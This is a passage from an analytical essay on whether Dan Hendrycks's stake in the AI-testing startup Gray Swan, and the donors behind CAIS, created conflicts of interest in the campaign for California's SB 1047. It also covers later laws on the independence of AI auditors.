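Total spending is $4 million a year, of which Gray Swan receives $1 million. The law accounts for half of that $1 million, or $500,000 a year. At ten times revenue, this adds $5 million to the company's value and $500,000 to the value of a 10 percent stake.

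The estimate is the product of six numbers, so doubling any one of them doubles the result. The most uncertain numbers could therefore change the result most. The table below varies one number at a time. The ranges are also assumptions.

| Input | Low and high values | Value to the shareholder |
|---|---|---|
| Covered developers | 2 to 12 | $125,000 to $750,000 |
| Yearly spending by each | $100,000 to $5 million | $100,000 to $5 million |
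| Gray Swan's share of spending | 5% to 50% | $100,000 to $1 million |
| Part caused by the law | 10% to 90% | $100,000 to $900,000 |
| Multiple of revenue | 5 to 20 | $250,000 to $1 million |
| Size of the stake | 1% to 33% | $50,000 to $1.65 million |

The result depends most on spending per developer and the size of the stake. The UK contract, worth about $165,000, provides a rough check on spending. That is a third of the amount assumed for each developer, and using it instead would reduce the shareholder's gain to about $165,000 also. But a single government contract is a poor guide to what a company with a $100 million model would pay for a year of testing.

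Gorrell and Gray Swan disagreed most about the part caused by the law, even though it has a narrower range. Gray Swan claimed that its business model was independent of the bill, which implies that this part was close to zero. If so, the shareholder would gain almost nothing, however large the other numbers are. Gorrell's argument requires this part to be substantial.

The stake gains $50 in value if all six inputs take their low values, and about $178 million if they all take their high values. Neither extreme is likely, but the range is too wide for anyone to state with confidence what Hendrycks stood to make. The example mainly shows that a meaningful personal gain did not require absurd assumptions.

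It also leaves out the risk that Governor Newsom would veto the bill, as he did, which would have lowered the price a buyer would pay for the shares in July 2024. Shares in a private startup are also hard to sell, and new investors usually dilute the founders. Other omitted factors could have made the shares worth more. Other states might have copied California's law, which would have brought in more developers or made the existing ones spend more. Gray Swan might also have found it easier to raise money while a bill like SB 1047 was moving through the legislature, before the bill had led to any sales of its tests.

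### Business without the law

Gray Swan found at least one customer without SB 1047. The British government hired the company before the bill had passed and had no duties under it. Gray Swan had also built both of its launch products before the legislature's final votes. This isn't conclusive, since a founder might build a product in the hope that a law will pass, but the company evidently had something to sell whether or not the bill passed.

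Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024, so no developer has since bought anything from Gray Swan to comply with it. Gray Swan's contracts with AI companies and governments since then are therefore better evidence of its independence from the bill than its own assurances in July. Contracts with the handful of developers that the bill was expected to cover would be the most informative. If those developers were voluntarily paying for outside attacks on their models, the law would have been responsible for less of Gray Swan's revenue than the half assumed in the example.

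Even a long list of such customers could not show that the law would have brought Gray Swan no extra business, because a mandate can increase sales for a company that already does well without one. Some customers may also have bought tests because they expected another law or because a competitor's accident had frightened them, and a list of contracts would not show why they bought.

Commercial success would also help Gorrell's argument in one respect. If Gray Swan went on to win the trust of the largest developers, it would probably have won a good share of any extra spending under SB 1047. In the worked example, strong voluntary sales suggest that the law would have caused a smaller part of the spending but that Gray Swan's share would have been larger, and the two effects partly cancel out. If the company had struggled after the veto, this might mean that it had needed the law, or only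 that developers did not want its products.

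## Was there a conflict of interest, and by what standard?

People who argued about Hendrycks and Gray Swan used "conflict of interest" in several senses. Gorrell meant that Hendrycks could profit from a bill he was promoting. The commenter who wrote about a hand in the cookie jar implied that Hendrycks had done something wrong, while Gray Swan referred only to the appearance of a conflict. By the more precise definition used in medical ethics, Hendrycks did have a conflict of interest while he held a stake in Gray Swan, although it was probably moderate and no rule seems to have forbidden it.

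### The standard definition

Medicine needed a definition of conflict of interest because drug companies pay many of the doctors who test and prescribe their products. Most later writers have used the one that the political philosopher Dennis Thompson gave in *Understanding Financial Conflicts of Interest* (1993). He defined a conflict as a set of conditions in which judgment about a primary interest "tends to be unduly influenced by a secondary interest" (quoted in Spevick, *Financial Conflicts of Interest in Biomedical Research*, 2003). The primary interest is whatever the professional is there to serve, such as a patient's welfare or the validity of a study. The secondary interest is usually money.

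The Institute of Medicine, which advised the American government on health, changed the wording slightly in a 2009 report. Columbia University's teaching page *Conflict of Interest* quotes its definition as "a set of circumstances that creates a risk" of undue influence. This makes it clearer that a conflict can exist when nobody's judgment has suffered. A doctor who owns shares in a drug company has a conflict even if she always prescribes the best drug. The definition depends on her circumstances because her patients cannot see her motives and she may misjudge them herself.

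Proving a conflict therefore does not prove misconduct, and a person of good character can still have a conflict. Hendrycks's reputation for being incorruptible, if Scott Alexander described it correctly, is a reason to think that the shares did not influence him, but it does not rule out a conflict.

Besides money, the Institute of Medicine listed professional advancement, recognition for personal achievement, and favors to friends and family as secondary interests. With a list that broad, almost everyone has some conflict, and Lemmens (1998) wrote in a Canadian medical journal that conflicts of interest exist in every walk of life. Thompson concentrated on money because it is easier to measure and regulate, not because he thought it was worse than the other motives.

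Since conflicts are so common, it matters more how severe one is than whether it exists. Thompson and the Institute of Medicine used two measures:

- The likelihood of undue influence, which rises with the value of the secondary interest, the length and closeness of the relationship, and the person's freedom to decide.
- The seriousness of the harm that could result, which depends on the importance of the primary interest, the number of people affected, and whether anyone reviews the decision.

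Applying this standard to a political campaign takes some care, because a bill's sponsors, unlike doctors, aren't expected to be impartial. But Hendrycks had other duties that a private stake could have affected. As the director of a charity, he had to put its mission ahead of his own finances. He also advised legislators on the risks of AI and how to test for them, and few of them could check that technical advice.

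Some legal scholars would define a conflict of interest more narrowly. They trace the idea to fiduciary law, which governs people such as trustees, lawyers and company directors who must act for someone else's benefit. On that view, Hendrycks could have had a conflict in his duties to CAIS, but not in what he told the legislature, because he owed it no such duty.

### Which rules applied

California's main conflict-of-interest law is the Political Reform Act, which voters adopted in 1974. Section 87100 of the *Government Code* prohibits "a public official" from making, taking part in or trying to influence a governmental decision in which the official knowingly has a financial interest. *Recognizing Conflicts of Interest*, a guide from the state regulator, the FPPC, also describes the test as one for public officials. A legal guide from the California Attorney General makes "Is a Public Official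 Involved?" the first step of the analysis.

The analysis stops at that step for Hendrycks, because he held no state office and sponsoring a bill does not confer one. The Act does cover some consultants, but generally those who work for a public agency under contract, and nobody has suggested that CAIS or the Action Fund had such a contract with the state. The result would have been different for an official of the Government Operations Agency who owned part of an audit firm while writing the rules for auditors under SB 1047.

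The disclosures required by lobbying law would not have revealed the stake either. California requires organisations that lobby to register and to report every quarter how much they spent, which bills they lobbied on, and what they gave to officials. The reports do not cover a director's private shareholdings, so the Action Fund's filings could show that it had lobbied for SB 1047 but would not be expected to mention Gray Swan. The state also forbids lobbyists to deceive officials about material facts, but Gorrell did not allege that anyone had done so.

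Charity law is less simple. A 501(c)(3) charity like CAIS must serve the public, and may benefit private parties only incidentally. In 1989 the U.S. Tax Court upheld the IRS's refusal to exempt a school for campaign workers because nearly all its graduates went to work for Republicans, even though the school's founders had not taken money from it. A critic could cite that case to argue that a charity must not spend its money building a market for its director's company.

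That argument would be hard to win against CAIS. The campaign for SB 1047 had an obvious public purpose, and any gain would have been spread among many firms that tested or audited AI models. Also, the Action Fund did the lobbying, and as a 501(c)(4) organisation it was subject to somewhat different rules. Both kinds of organisation face penalties if insiders take more from them than they give in return, but those penalties target inflated salaries and deals that unfairly favour insiders. Hendrycks would have gained from a change in state law that made his shares more valuable, not from a transfer by the organisation.

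Many charities also have conflict-of-interest policies. The IRS's sample policy asks directors to disclose financial interests in businesses that deal with the charity, and to leave the room while the board votes on the deal. Under a policy like that, a stake in Gray Swan would have needed disclosure if CAIS had hired the company or was considering it. But the policy could easily not cover a stake in a company that might gain from the charity's lobbying. Neither Gorrell nor Gray Swan has said what Hendrycks told the boards of CAIS and the Action Fund.

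Gorrell did not allege a breach of any of these rules, and no regulator or court appears to have found one. This is a fair point in Hendrycks's defense, but it does not settle the ethical question, because the rules mostly did not apply to someone in his position.

### The same test for both sides

Other people in the debate besides Hendrycks had money in AI. The table compares him with three others whose interests are well documented, using three questions.

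| Case | What was at stake | What was public, and when | Role claimed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hendrycks before divesting | A founder's stake in Gray Swan | His role from 16 July 2024; the stake from 25 July | Charity director, technical expert and advocate for the bill |
| Hendrycks after divesting | No equity or pay; his reputation and his ties to his co-founders | Announced in July 2024 | The same, and unpaid adviser to Gray Swan |
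| Zico Kolter | His interest as a Gray Swan co-founder; his duties to OpenAI | Both roles by 8 August 2024 | Professor and OpenAI board member |
| Fei-Fei Li | Her startup, World Labs | Press reports by July 2024; company launch in September | Stanford professor and AI researcher |
| Andreessen Horowitz | Investments in many AI companies | Publicly known throughout | Investor and advocate for startups |

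#### Hendrycks before the divestment

A possible defense of Hendrycks is that his two interests did not conflict. He ran a charity that wanted AI companies to test their models, and he owned part of a company that sold tests. SB 1047 might have served both. He may also have both founded the company and supported the bill because he thought advanced AI was dangerous. CAIS had published its statement on extinction risk well before Wiener introduced the bill, so he had a reason to want such a law apart from his shares in Gray Swan.

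This is a good reason to doubt that the stake decided which side he took, but a weaker reason to doubt that it influenced his position on the bill's details. Suppose that legislators had offered to drop a testing requirement in exchange for stronger whistleblower protections, and that the trade would have made no difference to safety. A shareholder in a testing company would have had a reason to refuse, even though the charity should have been indifferent. A campaign for a long technical bill involves many choices like this, most of them out of public view.

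The likelihood of influence, Thompson's first measure, was low for the overall position on the bill and higher for particular clauses. A founder's relationship with his company is close, but the gain was speculative and Hendrycks did not have the final say on the text. Amendments during the summer also removed the clauses most useful to a testing company, and the Action Fund still supported the bill.

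On the second measure, the potential harm was considerable, since the bill would have regulated an important industry and was meant to prevent mass casualties. But Wiener's staff and legislative committees reviewed the text closely, and well-funded opponents had a strong incentive to look for clauses that favored someone. Before July, however, none of them could take Hendrycks's stake into account unless he had told them about it privately.

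If he had not, his conduct is hardest to defend on disclosure. Companies have ordinary reasons to stay in stealth mode, and no rule required him to name his company. But when he testified on 2 July, he could have told the committee that he had an interest in a company working on AI safety, without naming it or describing its products.

#### Hendrycks after the divestment

Giving up the shares removed his financial interest, if he completed the transfer. A smaller conflict remained under the Institute of Medicine's broad definition, because he was still advising the company, presumably wanted his co-founders to do well, and would have looked good if it succeeded. Gray Swan could also have offered him equity again later, though there is no sign that it did.

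Interests of this kind are common among academics who advise companies, and few people would worry much about them. They were also public knowledge by the final votes. Hendrycks's divestment could not change any advice he had given while he held the stake, but legislators had a month to reconsider the clauses that advice might have affected, and they rewrote much of the bill in August.

#### Zico Kolter

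Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, co-founded Gray Swan with Hendrycks and others. OpenAI announced on 8 August 2024 that he had joined its board, and mentioned his role at Gray Swan in the announcement. About two weeks later, OpenAI wrote to Wiener to oppose SB 1047, arguing that the federal government should regulate frontier AI.

As a founder of Gray Swan, Kolter could expect to gain from the bill if it would have helped the company, but as an OpenAI director he owed a duty to an organisation that wanted to stop it. The letter does not show what he thought of the bill or whether he had any part in the decision to oppose it.

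Kolter's seat on OpenAI's board weakens the idea that Gray Swan's founders were working together to pass the bill, but only slightly, because people join boards for many reasons. The more lasting conflict, which has little to do with SB 1047, is that Kolter was helping to oversee OpenAI, which might buy safety tests, while he had an interest in a firm that sold them. Disclosure lets OpenAI's other directors deal with that conflict, for example by keeping him out of decisions about Gray Swan.

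#### Fei-Fei Li

Fei-Fei Li is a Stanford computer scientist known for ImageNet, a collection of labelled pictures that helped start the boom in deep learning. In an opinion article in Fortune on 6 August 2024, she argued that SB 1047 would harm open-source software, academic research and small companies. At the time, she was leading World Labs, a startup that builds AI models of three-dimensional space. The Financial Times had reported in July that investors including Andreessen Horowitz valued the company at more than $1 billion.

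Li's case most resembles that of Hendrycks before he divested. Both were respected researchers who took a public position on the bill while leading or advising a company that had not yet launched or had only just done so. The Financial Times had reported on Li's company, but a reader who knew her only as a Stanford professor would not have known about it.

The bill's likely effect on World Labs is as hard to estimate as its effect on Gray Swan. World Labs would have had no duties unless it trained a model using more than $100 million of computing power, which a startup with that valuation might eventually have done. It might also have lost access to open models if their developers had stopped releasing them, as Li warned they would. But Li had less control over the bill than Hendrycks, because she was commenting on a text that other people had written.

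Li's influence grew after the veto, when Newsom chose her to help lead a working group on frontier AI policy. By then World Labs had launched, so her interest was public. The group also recommended that outside parties assess developers' models, which does not look like an attempt to protect an AI company from scrutiny.

Li's company, World Labs, is no better evidence of bad faith than Hendrycks's shares in Gray Swan were. Anyone who dismissed either his support for the bill or her article opposing it because of a financial interest should have applied the same standard to the other.

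#### Andreessen Horowitz

Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that campaigned against the bill, had by far the largest financial interest of anyone in the table. It had invested in many AI companies, including Li's and the French developer Mistral, and a law that raised their costs could have reduced the value of its funds.

Yet the firm arguably had no conflict of interest. A conflict requires a duty that a financial interest could interfere with, and the firm's main duty is to earn money for the investors in its funds. Opposing a law that it thought would cost them money was consistent with that duty. The firm came closest to a conflict when it claimed to speak for startups in general, because the interests of the companies it funds may differ from those of their competitors.

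### The reply about neutral experts

Hendrycks's defenders could ask why his small stake in one startup should attract more criticism than Andreessen Horowitz's billions of dollars in investments. Critics can reasonably reply that a venture capital firm's interests are well known, so listeners can discount what it says. Listeners are more likely to trust the head of a research charity, so an interest they do not know about would mislead them more.

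A later California bill provides an example of open self-interest. In 2025 the AI auditing company BABL AI supported AB 1405, a bill to create a state register of AI auditors. *BABL AI Supports California's Groundbreaking AI Auditor Enrollment Bill* (Werner, 2025), the endorsement published on the company's website, describes BABL AI as a leader in AI auditing. The company might well gain from the law, and any reader of the statement could see why.

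The reply is limited because Hendrycks never presented himself as neutral about the bill. His organisation was an official sponsor and he was publicly asking people to support it, so legislators already had reason to treat him as an advocate. They lacked one fact about his finances until late July. Once they had it, he differed much less from a company that is open about its interest in a bill.

Being open about an interest also does not make a claim more accurate. Andreessen Horowitz had more money at stake and more to gain from exaggerating the bill's costs. Because it was open about its interest, legislators could more easily suspect exaggeration, but they still had to check whether its claims were true.

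### What a stake can prove

Readers could conclude from Gorrell's article that legislators should have checked what Hendrycks told them, or that they should have rejected SB 1047. The evidence supports the first conclusion much better than the second.

A speaker's interests matter when listeners have to take his word for something. Most committee members could not judge for themselves whether good tests for dangerous abilities already existed, so if Hendrycks told them that such tests did exist, a stake in a testing company was a reason to ask another expert. They would not have to take his word that the bill applied only to models costing more than $100 million, because they could check the bill's text.

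A stake in a bill can make an expert's endorsement less informative. Consider a hypothetical set of 100 good bills and 100 bad ones. An expert with no stake endorses 90 of the good bills and 30 of the bad ones, so 75 percent of the bills he endorses are good. An expert with a stake endorses 95 of the good bills and 60 of the bad ones, so about 61 percent of the bills he endorses are good.

Without any endorsement, a bill picked at random has a 50 percent chance of being good. The interested expert's support still raises that figure, though by 11 points instead of 25. It would lower the figure only if he were more likely to endorse bad bills than good ones, as he might be if his company would profit only from a badly written law. Gorrell did not show that Gray Swan was in that position, and it could have sold tests as easily under a well-designed law as under a poor one.

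Rejecting a position because one of its supporters has an interest also leads to a contradiction when both sides have interests. A legislator who followed this rule would have had to oppose SB 1047 because of Gray Swan and support it because of World Labs and Andreessen Horowitz's investments.

Hendrycks's stake in Gray Swan could count against the bill itself only if he had obtained a clause that helped the company and did little for safety. A legislator would have to find such a clause in the text, and could then remove it and keep the rest of the bill. Someone who thought the testing duty was useless or too expensive had a good reason to oppose it, whether or not Hendrycks owned shares.

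### How later laws treat auditors' conflicts

SB 1047 left most of the rules on auditors' independence to a state agency. Legislators later wrote more of these rules into statute, but California has been more willing to regulate AI auditors than to require the largest developers to hire them.

Wiener's next AI safety bill, SB 53, did not require audits when it reached the Assembly's privacy committee in July 2025. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), a staff analysis for the hearing on 16 July, proposed adding yearly third-party audits to check whether developers followed their own safety protocols. The audits would have started in 2030, to give what the staff called the "nascent industry of AI auditors" time to grow. The staff said they were following a recommendation from the working group Newsom set up after the veto.

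In a second analysis of SB 53, for a hearing on 11 September, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection listed the removal of the audits among the changes made to address opponents' concerns. The bill's sponsors were Encode Justice, Economic Security California Action and the Secure AI Project. Hendrycks's organisation, the CAIS Action Fund, was not a sponsor this time, yet a committee had again added outside audits to a Wiener bill. This suggests that the idea had plenty of support apart from anyone's interest in Gray Swan.

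Illinois went further and became the first state to require independent audits of frontier AI developers when Governor JB Pritzker signed a law on 6 July 2026, according to Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, a briefing from the law firm Skadden. The law, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315), requires developers with yearly revenue above $500 million to hire an auditor every year from 2028. The developer may not choose an auditor if either company has a financial interest in the other, and may not make the fee depend on the result. The auditor must name the people who worked on the audit and report any conflicts of interest they have.

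California enacted two laws on AI auditors on 9 September 2026. The first (CalMatters, *AB 1405*, 2026) requires anyone who audits AI systems for compliance with state law to register from 2029. An auditor may not take a job if it has a financial, business, employment "or other interest or relationship" that could reasonably be expected to impair its independence. Normal fees do not count as such an interest.

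AB 1405 also prohibits auditors from evaluating their own work, including any control or assessment they designed for the client. Gray Swan would have faced this conflict under SB 1047 if it had tried to audit a developer that used its tests. AB 1405 also bars individuals from negotiating for a job with a client during an audit, and from auditing work they were materially responsible for as the client's employee in the previous 12 months. Licensed accountants can follow their own profession's rules instead.

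The other California law creates designated auditors called independent verification organisations. According to GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), the Government Operations Agency must write the criteria for them by 2028, and must consider how each one manages its conflicts of interest and whether it is independent of the companies it assesses. Designated organisations must report changes in their funding that affect their independence. Developers do not have to use them, because SB 813 expressly states that it does not require anyone to undergo an audit.

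These laws restrict financial ties between an auditor and its client. None of them prohibits what Gorrell complained about, which was a person with shares in an auditing company campaigning for more audits. SB 813 directs the agency to consult AI auditors, where appropriate, when it draws up the criteria they will have to meet. Legislators evidently expected people with a commercial interest to help write the rules, as such people do in many other industries.

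Kolter's position in August 2024 shows how differently the laws can treat the same relationship. If Gray Swan had broken its promise to stay out of compliance auditing and offered to audit OpenAI while Kolter, one of its founders, sat on OpenAI's board, the Illinois ban might not have applied. That ban covers financial interests that the two companies have in each other, and a shared director is not obviously one. AB 1405 also covers business and other relationships, so it would probably have ruled Gray Swan out.

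## Did funders and advisory ties compromise the bill?

Critics were complaining about the money behind SB 1047 before Gray Swan launched. Garry Tan, chief executive of the startup incubator Y Combinator, which opposed the bill, saw a list of the bill's supporters with ties to effective altruism (EA). Some had received money from Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn. Tan replied, "EA just doing EA things." *California AI bill SB-1047 sparks fierce debate* (Goldman, 2024) reported the remark on 15 July, the day before Gray Swan's announcement.

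The wider charge is that one network of donors paid for the campaign and influenced the bill's wording, and that the bill served AI companies with ties to its backers. Donors linked to EA did pay for much of CAIS's work, but the evidence that they or any company shaped the bill for their own benefit is much weaker.

### Who paid for the campaign

Open Philanthropy was the main documented funder of CAIS. It has worked closely with Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. The *Center for AI Safety* page in Open Philanthropy's grants database lists four grants, and Good Ventures has its own record of one of them under the same title.

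| Award date | Amount | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| November 2022 | $5,160,000 | General support |
| February 2023 | $1,433,000 | A fellowship for philosophers, a workshop and competition prizes |
| April 2023 | $4,025,729 | General support |
| October 2023 | $1,866,559 | "Exit grant" for about a year of operations |
| Total | $12,485,288 | |

Gorrell's figure of about $10 million was therefore a little low. He may have left out the last grant, since the first three add up to $10.6 million. Quach wrote in Semafor that CAIS had received millions from Moskovitz, but this was probably the same money, so adding the two figures would count it twice. Newer accounts may call the funder Coefficient Giving, the name Open Philanthropy adopted on 18 November 2025 (Coefficient Giving, 2025).

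All four grants came before Wiener introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. The last came a month after he published his intent bill, and Open Philanthropy called it an exit grant, meaning that its regular support was ending. The money was supposed to last about a year, so it probably helped keep CAIS running for most of the campaign. But a funder that is leaving has less influence over a charity than one that might give again, so the timing suggests that Open Philanthropy was not trying to direct the campaign.

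CAIS also had other income. Longterm Wiki (2026), a website that compiles data on AI safety groups, puts the charity's revenue for 2022 to 2024 at about $33 million, based on CAIS's tax filings. Open Philanthropy's grants come to about 38 percent of that, a large share for one funder.

The lobbying arm, the CAIS Action Fund, kept its accounts separate from the charity's, and a grant to the charity was not a grant to the campaign. According to the nonprofit database Cause IQ, the Action Fund took in $718,870 in 2023 and listed Hendrycks as its unpaid president. Siviq, another database, shows revenue of $3,577,153 and spending of $2,394,762 in 2024. The Action Fund started 2024 with about $580,000 in net assets, so it must have raised most of what it spent that year. Some of the spending went to work on federal policy and in states other than California.

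Tallinn is the best-documented donor to the Action Fund, the lobbying arm of CAIS. *Initiative Committee*, a list of grants from the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which organises much of his giving, shows $1 million to CAIS and $1 million to the Action Fund in 2024. The Action Fund grant equals about 28 percent of that group's revenue for the year. His total may have been higher, because the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2024 S-Process Recommendations Announcement*, which covers a separate round of grants, also lists the Action Fund under his name. However, *Initiative Committee* gives only the year of the $1 million grants, so the money may have arrived after the veto on 29 September, too late to pay for the campaign.

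CAIS and the Action Fund kept separate accounts but were closely linked in practice. They shared a name and a leader, and the Action Fund's standing with legislators rested largely on research that CAIS had done with its donors' money. It is fair to say that Open Philanthropy supported the campaign indirectly, but this evidence does not show that it gave $12.5 million to lobby for SB 1047.

### The other two sponsors

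Encode Justice has a link to the same circle of donors. The Future of Life Institute's *2024 Grants* lists general support for the group. The institute, which Tallinn helped found, campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, and Quach reported that Elon Musk had given it millions of dollars. But Sneha Revanur started Encode Justice in 2020, when she was 15, so the donors did not create it to pass this bill.

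Of the three sponsors, the charge fits Economic Security California Action least well. Its parent, the Economic Security Project, grew out of a campaign for guaranteed income that Chris Hughes, another co-founder of Facebook, helped to start. The group opposes concentrated corporate power, so it had its own reason to support a bill that included CalCompute, a public alternative to computing power owned by a few large companies. To show that one network paid for all three sponsors, a critic would need to find the same donors in this group's accounts too.

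Tan's remark is therefore reasonable for CAIS, partly accurate for Encode Justice and doubtful for the third sponsor. Even where it is accurate, it doesn't show that the donors were in charge, because donors usually look for groups that already agree with them. Hendrycks would probably have wanted a law like SB 1047 whoever funded CAIS, though with less money he might have had fewer people to work on it.

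### Ties to AI companies

Hendrycks was also the safety adviser to Musk's company xAI, which the bill might have covered. By his own account, he received $1 a year and no equity. Quach reported the connection in June 2024, so it was public well before the final votes, unlike the Gray Swan stake.

Hendrycks took on his role at the data-labelling company Scale AI in November 2024, after the veto. He told Goldman that it paid "$12 a year instead of $1", again without equity. He also said that he and Scale AI had collaborated on research and model evaluation for the past year. That collaboration overlapped with the campaign for SB 1047, and a company that evaluates models might have gained from a law that required more testing. But Hendrycks would not have shared in that gain without equity, and a $12 salary is no financial motive.

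The more serious concern about unpaid roles is loyalty, because an adviser gets to know the people at a company and may come to see problems as they do. Hendrycks's role at xAI gave him access to Musk, who had an interest in how California regulated his competitors.

Musk endorsed the bill on X on 26 August 2024, two days before the Assembly's final vote. He said it was a tough call but that California should probably pass the bill. His endorsement helped the sponsors, but it also let critics point to an AI company owner who backed the bill and took advice from one of its main advocates. However, Musk had warned about the dangers of AI for years, since before xAI existed, and the bill would have applied to xAI as soon as it trained a large enough model.

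Two of the donors also had money in Anthropic. In May 2021 the company announced its first large funding round, worth $124 million, and named Tallinn as the lead investor and Moskovitz as a participant. Tallinn gave money to a group lobbying for AI regulation after investing in a company that the regulation would probably cover. Such a holding is a secondary interest that could affect a donor's judgment, though it is harder to say in which direction. An investor in Anthropic might want rules that hurt its competitors more than Anthropic, but he might equally want no rules, since they would cost Anthropic money too.

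### Bootleggers and Baptists

The economist Bruce Yandle explained such alliances in a 1983 article, using the example of American states and towns that banned Sunday alcohol sales. Baptists supported the bans because they thought drinking on the Sabbath was wrong, and bootleggers benefited because the bans closed their legal competitors for a day. The Baptists gave politicians a respectable reason to vote for the law, and the bootleggers could quietly support those politicians without having to argue for the law publicly.

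Yandle argued that a regulation is more likely to pass, and to last, when both Baptists and bootleggers support it. The Baptists need not be corrupt, or even know that the bootleggers exist. The model also doesn't imply that the law is bad, since a rule that makes someone rich may still prevent harm.

Marc Andreessen, a co-founder of Andreessen Horowitz, applied the "Baptists and bootleggers" model to AI in his June 2023 essay *Why AI Will Save the World*. His Baptists were people who sincerely believed that AI might destroy humanity. His bootleggers were mainly the heads of AI companies who would make more money if regulation protected them from startups and open-source competitors. He added that people who received salaries or grants to spread alarm about AI were probably bootleggers too, whatever they claimed to believe.

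That addition weakens the model. Almost every advocate has a salary or a grant, including those who campaign against regulation, so hardly anyone on either side would count as a Baptist. The original version is more useful because it can be checked. If SB 1047 was a case of bootleggers and Baptists, some business should have expected to gain from the bill and either supported it or at least not fought it.

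### Where the companies stood

The largest AI developers were the usual candidates for the bootleggers, but most of them did not behave as that theory predicts. Goldman reported in July 2024 that critics feared regulation would favor a few of them, such as OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Anthropic and Meta. Goldman also reported that many people had been suspicious when OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, asked Congress for regulation in 2023.

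| Company | Position on SB 1047 | Fit with the capture claim |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Opposed it and asked for federal rules instead | Poor |
| Google | Opposed it, as did trade groups that represent Google | Poor |
| Meta | Opposed it, partly because of its open models | Poor |
| Anthropic | Doubtful in June; asked for changes in July; said in August that the benefits probably outweighed the costs | Mixed |
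| xAI | Musk said in August that California should probably pass it | Better |

Anthropic is the most important case because Tallinn and Moskovitz are investors in it. Goldman reported that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called the bill premature in a podcast interview in June and said that companies should first agree on "responsible scaling policies", their own written plans for adding safeguards as models become more capable. Anthropic became more favorable only after the legislature had weakened the bill, and even then Amodei told Newsom that the company was not certain about it. If Tallinn and Moskovitz had paid for a campaign to help Anthropic, Amodei might have been expected to welcome the bill.

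Under the capture claim, it is also unclear who would have gained. The opponents Goldman interviewed said the bill could concentrate power in a few rich companies. A law can do this when compliance costs large and small companies the same amount. Suppose compliance cost every covered developer $5 million a year. That would be 5 percent of a $100 million annual training budget, but 0.5 percent of a $1 billion one. A startup below the bill's threshold would pay nothing, though it might hesitate to grow past the threshold.

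This mechanism would have helped the richest developers most. Google and Meta, which opposed the bill, were much richer than Anthropic and xAI, the companies with ties to its backers. The two smaller companies would have spent a larger share of their budgets on compliance.

Anthropic could have gained in a different way, because complying with the bill might have cost it less than its competitors. It had already published a responsible scaling policy in 2023, and the safety and security protocol in SB 1047 resembled that kind of policy. But Goldman also quoted Hendrycks as saying that most companies were already testing their models to comply with an executive order from President Biden. If Hendrycks was right, Anthropic's advantage would have been small.

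OpenAI, Google and Meta publicly opposed the bill, which is good evidence against the simplest form of the charge, that big AI developers used safety groups to get a law they wanted. A company loses some goodwill by opposing a bill in public, and these three would have had little reason to do so if they expected to profit from it.

AI developers' opposition to the bill does not rule out every kind of capture. A company can prefer no law at all and still gain on its smaller rivals if one passes. It can oppose a bill to win amendments, or wait and try to influence the agency that writes the detailed rules. The businesses that gain may also be suppliers, such as auditors and testing companies, as Gorrell argued about Gray Swan. Developers' opposition is not evidence either way about suppliers, so that argument has to be judged on the evidence about Gray Swan.

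### Did donors shape the text?

To show that a donor had influenced the bill's wording, critics could have cited a grant with conditions, a draft with a donor's changes, or an account from someone in Wiener's office. Tan cited no specific clause in the remark. Open Philanthropy described three of its four grants as general support, which a charity can spend as it likes, and made the other for academic work. A donor could still have asked for something privately, but critics would need separate evidence to show that.

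Anthropic's influence on the text is much better documented, because many of the changes it requested ended up in the bill. Two of the donors had invested in Anthropic, so a critic could accurately say that a company tied to the campaign's funders helped write the bill. But Anthropic made its requests openly, as other companies did, and it asked for a lighter law than the sponsors had proposed. Goldman quoted Wiener as saying that he had accepted some of the industry's suggested amendments and disagreed with others.

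Donors may have influenced the bill's focus indirectly. Open Philanthropy made its grants under a program on "potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence", and CAIS worked on catastrophic risks. When Wiener wanted help with a bill on powerful AI models, groups with this focus had staff who could help. People with other concerns about AI may have had less funding.

Some of the bill's opponents objected to this focus. Andrew Ng, a founder of the research group Google Brain, told Goldman he would like rules against non-consensual deepfake pornography. Daniel Jeffries, who ran the startup Kentauros AI, preferred rules for particular uses, such as autonomous weapons and self-driving cars. Wiener answered that other bills in the legislature dealt with deepfakes and discrimination, and that "you can't do everything in one bill."

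Their objection is about whose concerns get attention, and it would apply to almost any cause with wealthy supporters. It doesn't show that the bill was corrupt. A legislator could accept that donors had helped put catastrophic risk on the agenda and still think the risk was real and the bill's provisions were sensible.

### New accusations in 2025

The argument about money continued after SB 1047 failed. In October 2025, David Sacks, President Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, accused Anthropic of "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Nolan (2025) reported the dispute for Fortune in *Reid Hoffman rallies behind Anthropic in clash with Trump administration*. Amodei replied in a statement that there had been a "recent uptick in inaccurate claims" about Anthropic's policies.

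Sacks had a stronger case than the critics of SB 1047 in one respect, because this time a company openly wanted the law. Anthropic had been the only major AI developer to back SB 53, the more modest safety bill that Newsom signed in September 2025. But SB 53 also placed duties on Anthropic. A company could have supported it out of sincere fear of catastrophic harm or to burden its competitors, and we cannot infer Anthropic's motive from its support alone.

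The people in this dispute had financial interests too. Reid Hoffman, who defended Anthropic as "one of the good guys", is a partner at a venture capital firm that he said had invested in the company. Michigan Public's *Trump tech adviser David Sacks under fire over vast AI investments* (2025) reported that Sacks faced complaints for shaping policy while keeping hundreds of investments in technology.

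Sriram Krishnan, another White House adviser, made an accusation closer to the one against SB 1047. According to Nolan, he attacked an "AI safety industrial complex" and said that safety groups were trying to "sneak in" national laws through their influence in California. A California law can affect companies everywhere because so many do business there, but "sneak" is the wrong word for SB 1047. The legislature debated the bill in public for months, and Wiener told Quach in June 2024 that he wanted a state law partly because a future president could cancel Biden's executive order.

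### OpenAI's subpoenas

OpenAI pursued the question of funding through the courts. In August 2025, a sheriff's deputy brought Nathan Calvin a subpoena as he and his wife sat down to dinner. Calvin had spoken for the CAIS Action Fund during the SB 1047 campaign and was now general counsel of Encode, formerly Encode Justice. Encode, which had three full-time employees, also received a subpoena. Goldman (2025) described the episode in *A 3-person policy nonprofit that worked on California’s AI safety law* after Calvin made it public in October.

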